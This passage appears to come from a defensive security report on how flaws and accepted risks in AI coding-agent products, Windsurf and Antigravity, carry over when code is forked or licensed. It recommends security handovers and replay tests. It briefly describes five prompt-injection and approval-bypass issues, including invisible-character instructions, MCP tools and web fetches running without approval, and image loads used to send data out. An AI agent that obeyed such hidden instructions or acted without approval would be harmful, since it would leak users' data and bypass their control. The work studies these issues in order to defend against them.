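Code, patches and public records don't contain everything that a new owner needs to know. When a company sells or licenses an agent product, it should also hand over:

- every open security report, with the researcher's demonstration, and every closed report in which the attack worked
- the risks it has accepted, who accepted them, when and why
- the reasons for default settings that affect safety
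- contact details for the researchers, if they agree
- a list of protections that run on its own servers, in an extension store or in a model.

Accepted risks are easy to overlook because nobody is working on them. In *The Space Race*, Magid and Kupchik (2026) describe five issues they found in Antigravity. Google fixed three and left the other two open because it didn't think they crossed a security boundary. That may be a sound decision for Google's users, but a company that licensed Antigravity to run inside a bank might decide differently if it knew about the two open issues.

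The recipient should rerun the demonstrations on the code it receives, not just file the list. For each one, it can record that the attack fails, that a named person will fix the flaw by a certain date, or that a named person accepts the risk. Every demonstration that still works becomes a replay test. This keeps the handover useful after the people who wrote it have left. Most of the work is reproducing attacks already explained in it.

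No study has measured whether handovers prevent lost reports, so the evidence for them consists of examples like Windsurf. A handover fails if the recipient reads about a flaw and ships the product without fixing it. Handovers also require someone from the original team to pass on the information. Without that, a volunteer who forks an open-source project can build only a partial substitute from upstream's advisories, closed issues and documentation.

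### Which measure addresses which loss

| Measure | Missed fix | Delayed fix | Safeguard left behind | Undone fix | Lost report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay tests | Find it, if the fork runs upstream's new tests | Reveal it sooner | Find it, if the test is in the copied code | Find it before release | Keep the report alive as a failing test |
| One checkpoint, on by default | Makes the fix easier to port | Makes the fix easier to port | Helps if the checkpoint is in the copied code | Prevents many cases | No effect |
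| Ancestry records and VEX | List possible cases | Reveal it sooner | Help only through notes | Little effect | Can record accepted risks |
| Databases that follow history | List possible cases | Reveal it sooner | No effect | Little effect | No effect |
| Automated porting | Repairs many cases | Shortens it | No effect | Can restore the fix | No effect |
| Advance notice | Helps if the fork's team acts | Can prevent it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
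| Security handover | Helps at the time of the deal | Helps at the time of the deal | Identifies what to replace | Explains why the fix is there | Prevents it, if the recipient acts |

Missed and delayed fixes have the most remedies, and much of that work can be automated. Keeping safeguards from being left behind and reports from being lost depends mainly on people sharing information. A small team that could adopt only one of these practices should probably choose replay tests, which help to some degree with every kind of loss.

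### What would have caught the Antigravity issues

In Issue 1, the model decided whether a command needed approval. A checkpoint that was on by default would have prevented this, because each command would have needed the user's approval or a place on an allowlist. A replay test could have exposed the danger, but only if Google had repeated it enough times, because the model would sometimes have refused the command.

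Issue 2, the invisible instructions, came from Gemini, so Google needed to rerun the old demonstrations against its own models on each new product, which didn't require a handover from Windsurf. A single function that removed the invisible characters would have closed the issue, and a programmer could have tested that function without running a model.

**Issue 3 was that MCP tools ran without approval.** Google would have learned of this in July 2025 from a handover of open reports, including Rehberger's. A scripted test could then have confirmed it by requesting an MCP tool and finding that no approval prompt appeared.

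The same kind of test would have caught **issue 4, fetching web pages without approval**. The page-fetching tool had the same name in both products, so a test written for Windsurf might have run on Antigravity with few changes.

Issue 5, loading images from any server, is the clearest case for retesting the attacks in old reports, since Rehberger's Windsurf example also worked on Antigravity. The lasting fix would be to pass every outgoing request through one checkpoint, including requests from images, web pages and any features Google adds later.

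The other four measures (ancestry records, history-based databases, patch porting and advance notice) would have caught none of the five. They each depend on a published flaw or an existing fix, and Windsurf had released no fix for the flaws that Antigravity inherited.
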